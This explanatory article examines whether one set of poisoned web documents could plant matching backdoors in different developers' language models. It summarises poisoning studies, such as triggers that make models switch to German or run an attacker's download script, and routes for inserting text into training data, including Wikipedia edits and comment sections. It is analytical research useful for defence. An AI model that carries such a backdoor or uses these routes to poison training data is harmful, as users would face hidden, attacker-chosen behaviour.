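# Whether one set of poisoned web documents plants the same backdoor in different developers' models

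## What a planted backdoor is and how web text becomes a model

Large language models learn from text that their developers collect mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can in principle write text meant to change how a future model behaves. Researchers call this data poisoning. They have mostly studied whether such text changes one model. A further question is whether the same text, published once, would change several developers' models in the same way.

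In a harmless example, someone invents a word that occurs nowhere else and puts it on a few hundred public web pages, in passages that switch from English to German. Later, two companies that share no data release new chatbots. When a user asks either chatbot a question in English, it answers in German if the question ends with the invented word and in English otherwise. For this to happen, both companies must have collected the pages in their separate training text, and their different cleaning steps must have left the word and the German in place. Each model must also have learned to switch to German after the word, and must still do so after whatever its company did to turn it into an assistant.

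### The terms

Each of those pages is a poisoned document, a text that someone writes to change how a trained model behaves and places where developers may collect it for training. The invented word is the trigger, the part of the input that sets off the behaviour. A trigger can also be a pattern or a meaning. The German answer is the payload, the behaviour the attacker wants the trigger to set off. The backdoor is the learned behaviour as a whole, which appears only when the input contains the trigger. Testers can easily miss it in ordinary evaluation, since they have no reason to type the trigger.

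Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor of this kind. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training on a mixture of clean and poisoned text until the trigger made it switch from English to German. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the payload. They also counted how often the model stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger, and when it contained a string that looked similar to the trigger. The last check was needed because a model that switches to German at any odd word has not learned the specific trigger. The team put the poisoned samples directly into one model's training data, so the experiment shows that a model can learn the backdoor, but not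 whether a poisoned web page would end up in a model's training data.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were drawn per prompt, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of answering each triggered prompt in German. A tester who draws one answer per prompt will record a success rate of about 10%. A tester who draws ten, and counts the prompt as a success if any answer is in German, will record about 65% for the same model (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the draws are independent).

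A planted belief differs from a backdoor, though poisoned documents can produce both. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested, without any trigger, which of two statements, identical except for the swapped names, each model rated as more probable. Such a slant is present for every user who raises the subject, so ordinary questions can reveal it. It is also hard to trace, because two chatbots may have learned to prefer the same aircraft maker from thousands of honest pages, whereas they can hardly both switch to German at the same invented word by coincidence.

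A backdoor also differs from what security researchers call prompt injection, in which a model obeys a command that it reads while in use. For example, a chatbot with web search may open a page containing such a command. The command affects the model only through the conversation and doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the behaviour stops when the page is taken away. However, a web page can also trigger a backdoor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a partner in the study by Souly and colleagues, notes that someone might put a trigger on a website to make a backdoored model unusable whenever it retrieves that site. In that case the page supplies only the trigger, and the response comes from training.

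### From web page to model

A page with the invented word, say a blog post about bicycle repair, has to pass through the training pipeline to get from the raw crawl into a released model. Most of what outsiders know about that pipeline comes from developers who publish their data. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) notes that the companies behind GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. A closed developer's pipeline may therefore differ from the published ones at any step. The fullest public account is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI and gives counts at nearly every stage.

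#### Crawling

A program first has to fetch the post. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that has gathered more than 250 billion pages since 2007 and publishes them in periodic snapshots. Many site owners tell crawlers to stay away. Developers also use different snapshots. Soldaini and colleagues used 25 from 2020 to 2023, while Ettinger and colleagues used 104 through the end of 2024, so a post from early 2024 could appear in the second corpus but not the first.

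#### Text extraction

The archive stores the post as HTML, the code behind a web page. An extraction program keeps what its rules identify as the main text and drops menus, sidebars and other clutter. If it drops the passage with the invented word, that passage does not enter the corpus. Three large open corpora use three different extractors: resiliparse for DCLM, trafilatura for FineWeb and jusText for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three on the same crawled pages and put the results through one fixed set of filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one.

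#### Deduplication

The web contains many duplicate documents, which developers remove because repeated text wastes training. They find identical documents by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. They find near-identical ones by estimating how much wording two documents share. In Ettinger and colleagues' pipeline, removing identical documents cut the total from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion, and removing near-identical ones cut it to 9.8 billion.

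Developers differ in how widely they search for copies and in which copy they keep. Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recent of a group of near-duplicates, whereas *CORTEX* (2026), a pipeline that works within a single snapshot, keeps the earliest of a group of identical texts. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, were deduplicated only in separate portions. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) report in *Nemotron-CC* that roughly 80% of each dataset is still near-duplicates.

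#### Quality filtering

Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, too full of symbols or in the wrong language. Ettinger and colleagues apply these rules before deduplication, and the rules alone cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. A learned classifier then scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble examples of good text.

Each developer picks its own examples and cut-offs. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores pages for educational value, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that filtering with it raises the share of pages on teaching and history and lowers the share on business, entertainment and travel. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a Chinese and English model, instead uses fine-tuned language models to grade each page for factual accuracy, information density and several other qualities. The classifier score at which a page counts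 as English also varies, from 0.5 in Dolma to 0.3 in Nemotron-CC, which could matter for a post partly in German.

*FLUX* (2026), which describes another Common Crawl pipeline, argues that existing pipelines share a largely uniform design and differ mainly in how aggressively they filter. The steps that *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists for FineWeb and DCLM partly support this. Both extract text, apply rules of thumb and remove near-duplicates, and the clearest difference is that DCLM adds a learned classifier. But similar designs can still produce different sets of pages. The 61% figure came from changing one component and keeping everything after it the same.

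#### Rewriting

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite low-scoring pages in an encyclopedic style and to turn high-scoring ones into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts. Of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens (word fragments), 1.9 trillion are synthetic. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu contain no rephrased text, so a model trained on either would get the bicycle post in its author's wording, while a model trained on Nemotron-CC might get the original, a paraphrase or both.

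#### Mixing

The developer then combines the web text with code, books, papers and other sources in chosen proportions, called the data mixture. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best one. In that mixture, web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. It includes 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion cleaned web documents. The web share varies only moderately among open developers, from about 81% in the original Dolma to 73% in the blend that Su and colleagues used for their tests. For a single page, repetition may matter more than the web share, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately repeat high-scoring documents, so a post could appear several times in one corpus and be absent from another.

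#### Tokenization

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, often pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. An invented word usually becomes several tokens. Vocabularies differ between developers, so two models may receive the same invented word as different sequences of tokens. The vocabulary of Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 152,000 entries, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

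#### Pretraining

The model now learns to predict each token from those before it, adjusting its weights after every batch of text. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran two much shorter stages on selected material. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. A single 1,000-token post would make up one part in 5.9 billion of the first corpus and one in 23.8 billion of the second. Still, in experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them.

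#### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers turn it into one through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. The scale of this training varies widely. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam ran for four weeks and generated over 100 million attempts at tasks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. If the bicycle post has left a habit in the model, that habit has to persist through this unrelated training.

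### Why an outsider could place text there at all

For years, researchers who studied the effects of poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two weaknesses in how people assembled datasets at the time.

One weakness affects datasets that are lists of web addresses, mostly of images, which each user downloads afresh. Domain names lapse when owners stop paying for them, and a new owner can serve different content there. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. This weakness mostly does not apply to the bicycle post, because Common Crawl distributes stored copies of pages, and a later change of ownership does not alter them.

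The second weakness, which is more relevant here, is that many training sets draw on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot contains whatever was on a page when it was taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public edit records that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they said that limits on editing and bans on offending addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. However, they also assumed only one attempt per article, which could make the estimate too low.

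Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training corpus. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and focused instead on public comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they do not own. But Dolma 3's cleaned pool still holds 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. If 6.5% of them were altered, that would be about 430,000 documents, and even a rate a thousand times lower would leave about 430.

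In their 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains this way and found none. They told the maintainers of all ten datasets they had examined, and six of those datasets now come with hashes that let users check whether an image has changed. They also notified Wikimedia's researchers, who acknowledged the problem. They had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare a page against and no editor to undo a bad change. Even so, getting poisoned documents into a developer's training set remains the harder part of an attack. Anthropic argues that this already constrained attackers more than the number of documents they could write.

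## What it takes for two developers' models to carry the same backdoor

Two developers' models carry a matching backdoor when all of the following hold:

1. Enough documents from one poisoned set end up in both developers' training corpora.
2. Both models learn the link between the trigger and the payload.
3. The link survives both developers' post-training.
4. In both released models the same trigger sets off the same payload at a measurable rate, and clean control models do not show it.

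The definition requires a common origin as well as common behaviour. If one company built its chatbot on the other's published weights, both chatbots might switch to German at the invented word, but only one company's corpus would have contained the poisoned pages.

A rate is "measurable" if it can be distinguished from a clean model's. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into chatbots. They called an attack persistent if its effect was still measurable against models trained without the poison.

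The clean model used for comparison has to match the poisoned one in everything except the poison. In the belief experiment by Graf and colleagues, the largest poisoned model preferred the company favoured by the poison in 54.0% of test pairs after fine-tuning. The matching clean model did so in 51.3% and the smallest clean model in 56.5%. Comparing the largest poisoned model with the smallest clean one would therefore make the poison appear to have reduced the preference for that company.

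An unusual payload makes the comparison easier, because even a low success rate is informative when models almost never produce the payload otherwise. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The clean models never produced it, even when the prompt contained the trigger, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

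### Hard cases

If a trigger makes one developer's model comply with harmful requests and another's produce nonsense, the backdoors have different payloads and do not match, even though both models learned the trigger from the same documents. Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, but the trigger often made their text incoherent. The team suspects that the models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. If so, a more capable model might show the intended payload after training on the same documents. However, all of these models were trained with one team's recipe, so the experiment does not show that two developers' models would diverge.

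A success rate of 90% in one model and 1% in the other counts as a match, as long as the 1% is clearly above the clean control. But any account of the result should report both rates, because the users of the two models face very different risks. A 1% rate is also easy to miss. A tester who samples one answer to each of 100 triggered prompts has a 37% chance of never seeing the payload.

Part of such a gap can come from how many answers testers draw per prompt. Hu and colleagues drew 32 and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one answer contained the payload. By that measure, their 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.7% with the more effective of two triggers. If every prompt were equally likely to set off the payload, each answer would have only about an 8% chance of containing it.

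Models can also differ in how well they learn the same backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put the same eight backdoors into several Qwen3 and Llama 3 models by continuing their pretraining on text that contained equal shares of poison. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned a backdoor meant to make it write only in lower case, but the Qwen model of the same size learned it only weakly. Since the researchers fed the poison in directly, the difference must have come from how the models learned, not from what they received.

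The payload may also appear in both base models (the models as they stand after pretraining) but not in the chatbots made from them. The base models then share a backdoor even though the released chatbots don't, which matters if a developer publishes its base model for others to build on. Souly and colleagues produced this kind of loss in one model, a Pythia model that switched to German at the trigger. After they trained it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

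Hu and colleagues found the reverse. Their backdoor barely showed in the base models, which had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, but it emerged once fine-tuning on clean examples taught them that format. Some payloads cannot be tested in a base model at all. Souly and colleagues give the example of compliance with harmful requests, which a base model shows with or without a trigger because it continues whatever text it gets. Testing two base models for a shared backdoor can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

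### How many documents arrive

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of which developers a planted set would affect. Let N be the number of planted documents and pᵢ the inclusion probability for developer i, the chance that a given planted document ends up in that developer's final corpus. The expected number of planted documents in the corpus is N × pᵢ. If a model needs k of them to learn the backdoor, developer i's model should learn it when N × pᵢ is at least k.

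Suppose someone plants 10,000 documents and three developers keep 10%, 4% and 1% of them. Let k be 250, the number that sufficed in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

| Developer | Share kept | Expected documents | At least 250? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1,000 | Yes |
| B | 4% | 400 | Yes |
| C | 1% | 100 | No |

The models of A and B would learn the backdoor and C's would not. The shares are invented, although 4% is close to what Graf and colleagues' simulation of one pipeline implies for comments already on a page. They also point out that the number of documents to plant is the number needed divided by the inclusion probability. Reaching C would take 25,000 documents here, so a set meant to affect all the developers has to be large enough for the one that keeps the smallest share.

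A's and B's models could learn the same backdoor from mostly different documents, provided that every document in the set teaches the same link. If A and B chose documents independently, A's 1,000 and B's 400 would have only about 40 in common (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.04).

### Why developers' outcomes are not independent

Even if a developer collects enough of the poisoned documents, its model may not learn the link, or post-training may remove it. Suppose a developer has a 0.75 chance of collecting enough documents, its model then has a 0.8 chance of learning the link, and the link then has a 0.5 chance of surviving post-training. The developer's overall chance of releasing a backdoored model is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3.

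If three developers each have a 0.3 chance of releasing a backdoored model and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.3³ = 0.027. For two developers it is 0.09. If instead a single common cause decides the outcome for everyone, such as whether Common Crawl fetched the pages, either all three release a backdoored model or none does. The chance for all three is then 0.3, about eleven times as high as when the outcomes are independent. It cannot exceed 0.3, because all three cannot be affected more often than any one of them.

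Different developers' outcomes are probably partly dependent. Suppose three developers use a shared crawl that has a 0.5 chance of picking up the poisoned pages. If it does, the backdoor has a 0.6 chance of surviving each developer's own later steps, independently of the others. Each developer's chance of ending up with the backdoor is then 0.3, but the chance that all three do is 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.108, four times the 0.027 it would be if their outcomes were fully independent. Dependence can also lower the joint chance, for instance if one developer's filter tends to keep the pages that another's removes.

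Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, developed a measure of this kind of dependence for a different problem, job applicants whom every employer's screening software rejects. They divide the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the product of the systems' separate failure rates:

H = P(all systems fail) / [P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …]

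The value is 1 if failures are independent and above 1 if they coincide more often than independent failures would. If we replace "fails" with "carries the backdoor", the value for the shared-crawl example is 4.

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether systems built from shared components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made failures coincide more. Sharing a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the model was adapted. Failures coincided more when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they fine-tuned it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work to support the claim that a shared foundation model makes exclusion worse, but that claim is stronger than the mixed results support.

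These experiments make it plausible that shared web text makes different developers' outcomes more similar, and that different post-training can reduce that similarity. But they measured classification errors in much simpler systems, so they don't provide an estimate for backdoors.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes the broader worry that many decision-makers who rely on one algorithm are vulnerable in the way a single-crop farming system is, because one unexpected shock can harm all of them. A poisoned document set would be such a shock. But the paper's proof shows that a shared algorithm can worsen a group's decisions even without a shock, and even if the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone, so it doesn't settle how far one poisoned set would spread.

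### Where the simple model breaks down

The expected count is a good guide only if each document passes or fails independently. B, with an expected count of 400, would then almost always end up with between 340 and 460 documents, safely above the threshold. But deduplication removes similar documents together, so if the 10,000 documents are near-copies, a developer may keep just one.

The average is also misleading when a filter accepts or rejects similar documents as a batch. Suppose B has a 4% chance of keeping all 10,000 documents and a 96% chance of keeping none. Its expected count is still 400, but its chance of a backdoor has dropped from near certainty to at most 4%. C's expected count is still 100, but its model's chance of learning the backdoor has risen from practically zero to as much as 1%. Graf and colleagues found that deduplication did not affect the survival of comments in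 their simulation. But they tested short passages on otherwise different pages, so the result is weak evidence about pages that are near-copies.

The threshold k also varies. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the worked example, into the training text of a 4-billion-parameter model. After all post-training, the trigger set off the payload on only 1.4% of prompts, with 32 answers drawn for each. They did this in a single training run, using the less effective of their two triggers. The worked example's figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who used a simpler payload, gibberish, and measured it before any post-training. Because the experiments differ in both payload and post-training, comparing them cannot show which made the backdoor harder to plant.

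Developers' own settings also change k. Souly and colleagues planted the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning and varied the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. An attack success rate above 80% took 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest. If pretraining behaves similarly, each developer has its own threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 500 for B would leave only A with the backdoor, so no two models would match. If C's threshold were 80 instead, all three models would have the backdoor.

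Finally, k marks a steep rise in the backdoor's success rate rather than a sharp cut-off. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to their fine-tuning results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 1,000 training examples in total, the curve gives a success rate of about 19% for 10 poisoned examples and 61% for 20, and it levels off near 86%. A developer whose data falls just short of the threshold may therefore release a model with a weak backdoor that a short test could easily miss.

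## How much web text different developers' corpora share

In the example of three developers who use one crawl, the shared source linked their outcomes. The strength of this link in practice depends on how much text their finished corpora share. Most open corpora start from the same archive, Common Crawl, but each developer extracts, filters and deduplicates the pages in its own way, so the remaining documents overlap much less than the original pages.

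Two models can learn the same backdoor from different documents in one poisoned set. Overlap between corpora still matters because it indicates whether developers tend to keep the same pages, and so whether a poisoned set is likely to end up in several developers' corpora.

### How to count shared text

The easiest way to check whether two corpora both contain the bicycle post with the invented word is to look for the post's web address in both. This misses copies of the post at other addresses. It also counts a match even if the post changed between the two crawls, or if one developer's extraction program dropped the passage with the invented word.

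An exact-text comparison matches documents that have equal hashes. It produces almost no false matches, but it misses a true match if one copy has even a single extra space or leftover menu item.

To find near-duplicates, researchers split each document into short overlapping runs of words or characters, then estimate what fraction of all the distinct runs in two documents appear in both. They usually make this estimate with a method called MinHash and count the documents as near-duplicates if the fraction is above a chosen threshold, such as 80%.

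A passage comparison checks whether two documents share a run of words, even if the rest of their text differs. This would be the best way to find a planted comment on an otherwise ordinary page, but the overlap studies described below match only web addresses or whole documents.

Even once the shared documents have been counted, the percentage depends on which total they are divided by. Suppose one corpus has 100 million documents, another has 20 million, and 15 million are in both. Together they contain 105 million different documents (100 + 20 − 15). The shared documents are 14% of that combined total, 75% of the smaller corpus and 15% of the larger one. If a poisoned document is in the smaller corpus and is typical of it, there is a 75% chance that the larger corpus has it too. For a typical document in the larger corpus, the chance that the smaller one also has it is 15%.

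To tell whether two developers favour the same pages, we also need to know the size of the pool they chose from. If both chose from 1 billion pages, one kept 10% and the other 2%. Independent choices would give them about 2 million pages in common (1 billion × 0.10 × 0.02), so the 15 million they share is 7.5 times the number expected by chance. If the pool had only 200 million pages, the number expected by chance would be 10 million and the ratio would be 1.5. This ratio is the measure H from the previous section, with "keeps the page" in place of "carries the backdoor".

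### Why the counts disagree

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora by web address, where available, and by exact text. Three web corpora, C4, mC4-en and OSCAR, shared 6,767,877 addresses but only 12,854 identical texts.

Some of those pages may have changed between crawls, but two other results suggest that formatting is a large part of the explanation. mC4-en was built from a superset of the crawl data behind C4. If it contained every C4 document, these would make up about 9% of it (365 million of 3.9 billion), but the exact-text comparison put the figure at 0.04%. The comparison also found no identical texts between S2ORC and peS2o, two collections of academic papers, even though peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC. A very low exact-text overlap is therefore weak evidence that two corpora contain different pages.

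Near-duplicate matching tolerates small differences in formatting, and it can give a higher or lower figure than address matching. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev et al., 2026) reports both for a crawl of German academic websites that is separate from Common Crawl. Of the crawl's German web pages, 6.2% had an address that also appears in the German part of FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, and 11.3% had a likely near-duplicate there. The second figure is higher partly because the same text can appear at several addresses. Among PDFs, 16.9% matched FinePDFs, another Common Crawl collection, by address and 15.6% by text. The text figure may be lower because the two teams extracted different text from the same files. The near-duplicate figures count candidate matches that the *RefinedGAW* team did not verify individually.

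Shared web addresses may be a better guide to shared text when one team builds both corpora. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two versions of a collection of South Slavic web text. A simple formula predicted the share of near-duplicate texts from the share of addresses in common, with errors of 0.4 to 5 percentage points. The test was lenient because it reused the pairs of corpora that had produced the formula, only measuring overlap as a share of the older version instead of the newer one. The result is also weak evidence that the formula would work for two developers with different pipelines.

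A text comparison between Nemotron-CC and an unrewritten corpus would also miss many pages that contributed to both, because Nemotron-CC contains rephrased text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) searched training data for test questions by matching runs of words, but skipped Nemotron-CC because this method cannot detect rephrasing.

### How much of the source is shared

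Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb. These are shares of documents, and the web's share of the tokens Olmo 3 was trained on could be lower, because academic PDFs are long and developers reweight their sources. The percentages also don't measure how much the corpora overlap, since two corpora could each take all their documents from Common Crawl and have none in common.

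Developers also take different amounts of the archive. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) lists one snapshot for C4, 84 for RedPajama-V2, 90 for RefinedWeb and 96 for FineWeb. The TxT360 dataset itself covers 99.

This difference may matter little for a page that stays online unchanged, because the archive can collect the same text repeatedly. One sample record in the TxT360 documentation, from a shopping blog, has 166 copies spread over 57 snapshots. A developer who used only a few dozen snapshots could easily have picked up that text. But one record may not be typical, and many pages seem to be much shorter-lived. Idahl and colleagues compared 26 crawls of German academic sites, made about six months apart over more than twelve years, and found that only 32% of the distinct web texts appeared in more than one crawl. The share of pages that persisted is probably higher, since they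 counted exact texts and even a changed date makes a page count as new. Still, two developers who crawl the same sites a year apart could miss much of each other's text.

### How much of the selected text is shared

Merging several corpora and removing the duplicates between them gives an estimate of how much they overlap. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Zyphra built a dataset for its Zamba2 models by merging DCLM, a broad version of FineWeb-Edu, the Common Crawl part of Dolma and Zyphra's earlier dataset, Zyda-1. Removing duplicates across the four corpora, with a similarity threshold of roughly 85%, cut about 11% of the tokens and 13% of the documents.

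This 11% understates how much text the corpora share, because the team kept one copy of each duplicate. If the four corpora had been identical, the same procedure would have removed 75%. Each corpus's loss also depends on its priority in deciding which copy to keep. FineWeb-Edu came first and lost nothing, DCLM came second and lost 13% of its tokens, and Dolma's web text came last and lost 20%. Because only FineWeb-Edu ranked above DCLM, DCLM's loss is a reasonable estimate of how much of DCLM also appears in the broad version of FineWeb-Edu.

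Repetition within a corpus complicates overlap figures. Zyphra reports that one group of near-duplicates in DCLM, apparently from advertising, had close to a million documents. If another corpus contains that text once, a comparison could count either one shared document or a million.

For a poisoned set meant to affect many developers, overlap among three or more corpora matters more than overlap between two. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) pooled seven Arabic, five Turkish and six Hindi corpora, applied their own filters for each language, and grouped documents that were at least 80% similar. The table, calculated from the paper's totals, gives the share of distinct text that appeared in several corpora, measured in tokens after near-duplicates were removed.

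| Language | In 2 or more corpora | In 3 or more | In 4 or more | In 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30% | 14% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Turkish | 33% | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| Hindi | 34% | 20% | 9% | 2% |

About two thirds of the text in each language appeared in only one corpus. The paper also reports that over 40% of Arabic tokens are duplicated between sources. That is more than the remaining third because it is the share of tokens removed when the corpora were merged, which counts every extra copy and may include copies within a single corpus.

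The results for English support the same conclusion, although they probably underestimate the overlap because they count only exact matches. Elazar and colleagues found that the largest set of texts shared by three or more corpora contained 1.7 million texts, less than 1% of the distinct texts in any of those corpora.

#### Corpora built from other corpora

Some of the largest overlaps exist because one team reused another team's cleaned data. Half of the distinct documents in RedPajama also appear in C4, which RedPajama includes as a source. Half of those in OpenWebText also appear in The Pile, which includes OpenWebText. CulturaX merges OSCAR with mC4, the multilingual version of C4, which probably explains much of the 9 billion tokens of near-duplicate Arabic text that C4 and CulturaX share. These two corpora are not independent, although Alrashed and Orabona treat each corpus as an independent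 vote on a document's quality.

Developers who reuse the same open corpus have more text in common than developers who only start from the same crawl. A poisoned document that gets through the filters of a popular open corpus reaches every developer who adopts that corpus, unless the developer's own later steps remove it. For example, Zyphra's Zyda-2 takes about two thirds of its tokens from DCLM, whose documents Zyphra deduplicated but did not filter further for quality. A poisoned document in DCLM could therefore have reached the training data of the Zamba2 models fairly directly.

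Alrashed and Orabona's method could increase the overlap between developers' corpora. They propose keeping only documents that appear in at least two corpora, reasoning that more than one team's filters have accepted them. For Arabic, models trained on text selected this way scored 4.5% higher than models trained on ArabicWeb24, the best single corpus. But the method would also favour any poisoned document that two other teams had kept.

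#### Independent crawls and unusual pipelines

Overlap can be low even between corpora in the same language. Idahl and colleagues compared their German web pages and PDFs with three reference collections and found no near-duplicate candidate for 88% of the combined set. Much of this difference arises because they followed links deep into about 150 academic domains. Their classifier labelled 60% of the resulting German pages as academic research, compared with 3% in FineWeb2. The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to two general-purpose crawls, which would probably overlap more.

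Corpora built from the same source can also share less text when their pipelines differ. In Alrashed and Orabona's comparison, ArabicWeb24 kept 93.8% of its documents after the merger, whereas the Arabic part of FineWeb2 kept 56%. They suggest that ArabicWeb24's processing recovers good text from Common Crawl that other pipelines drop. However, their procedure keeps the first copy of a document that it reads, so corpora read earlier lose fewer documents. This may explain part of the difference.

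### How far quality classifiers agree

Quality classifiers are one reason why corpora from the same archive differ. Su and colleagues ran the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM on a single Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. At least one of the two classifiers rated 11.4 million documents as high quality:

| Rated high quality by | Documents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
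| FineWeb-Edu's only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
| DCLM's only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

DCLM's classifier selected 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected, and FineWeb-Edu's selected 16% of the documents that DCLM's selected. Only 368 domains appear in both classifiers' top 1,000.

Unsurprisingly, the classifiers prefer different pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores educational value, while DCLM's was trained on instructions with model answers and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

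The two classifiers still agree more often than they would by chance. In a larger sample of 13 snapshots, DCLM's classifier rated 11% of the text as high quality and FineWeb-Edu's rated 8%. If their judgements were independent, DCLM's would have approved about 11% of FineWeb-Edu's choices, but it approved 22%, which gives an H of about 2. This estimate is rough, because the 22% is a share of documents in one snapshot, while the 11% and 8% are shares of tokens in 13. It suggests that a page that passes one strict classifier is about twice as likely as an average page to pass the other, but will still usually fail it.

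This result applies to developers who keep only the top tenth or so of the web, and broader corpora should overlap more with everyone else's. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues scored each document with three classifiers, including DCLM's, and kept the highest score, which raised the high-quality share to 25%. The full dataset also keeps documents from the lower quality levels and contains about four times as many unique tokens as DCLM. A page in a strictly filtered corpus therefore has a good chance of being in a broad one, at least in rewritten form, but most pages in the broad corpus will not be in the strict one, as in the example with 75% and 15%.

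Tokpanov and colleagues noticed that quality classifiers often gave very different scores to documents that differed only slightly. In one group of near-duplicates from DCLM, the scores ranged from about 0.04 to about 0.2. They suggest that the classifiers may be fragile, or that deduplication may have grouped some documents wrongly. If the classifiers are fragile, two developers using the same one could keep different copies of a planted text, or one could keep a copy and the other none. This would affect a set of many copies less than a single page, unless deduplication first reduced the set to one copy.

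### What can be inferred about closed developers

All of these measurements come from open corpora. For closed models, researchers often have to study a reproduction of the training data. Elazar and colleagues, for example, examined RedPajama, an attempt to reproduce the training data for Meta's LLaMA, and OpenWebText, which imitates the data for GPT-2. They note that neither LLaMA nor GPT-2 was trained on the exact version they examined. The overlap between two reproductions is therefore only a rough guide to the overlap between the originals.

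The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Such a summary can show which sources a developer used, but not which documents it kept. If two developers both report using Common Crawl, an outsider can infer that the same poisoned page may have been available to both. To estimate the chance that both kept it, the outsider would also need to know their snapshots, extraction programs, deduplication rules and quality cut-offs. Overlap varies even among open corpora that rely on Common Crawl. RedPajama includes C4 as a source, while only 13% of DCLM's tokens matched the broad version of FineWeb-Edu.

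A developer that doesn't list Common Crawl as a source may still have a page that Common Crawl collected, because its own crawler may have visited the same site. Idahl and colleagues' separate crawl, for example, collected some of the same German pages as FineWeb2. Site owners can use a crawler's published name to block it, but outsiders can't tell from the name which of the pages it fetched ended up in training. Two developers can also get the same article through different routes, since a publisher's licensed archive may contain articles that are also on the open web. However, a stranger would usually find it harder to add text to an edited archive than to a public comment section.

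A closed developer's inclusion probability pᵢ remains unknown even if every source is public. To find out whether a particular document was in the developer's training data, outsiders have to look for traces of it in the model's output.

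## Canary strings and memorized text as signs of shared documents

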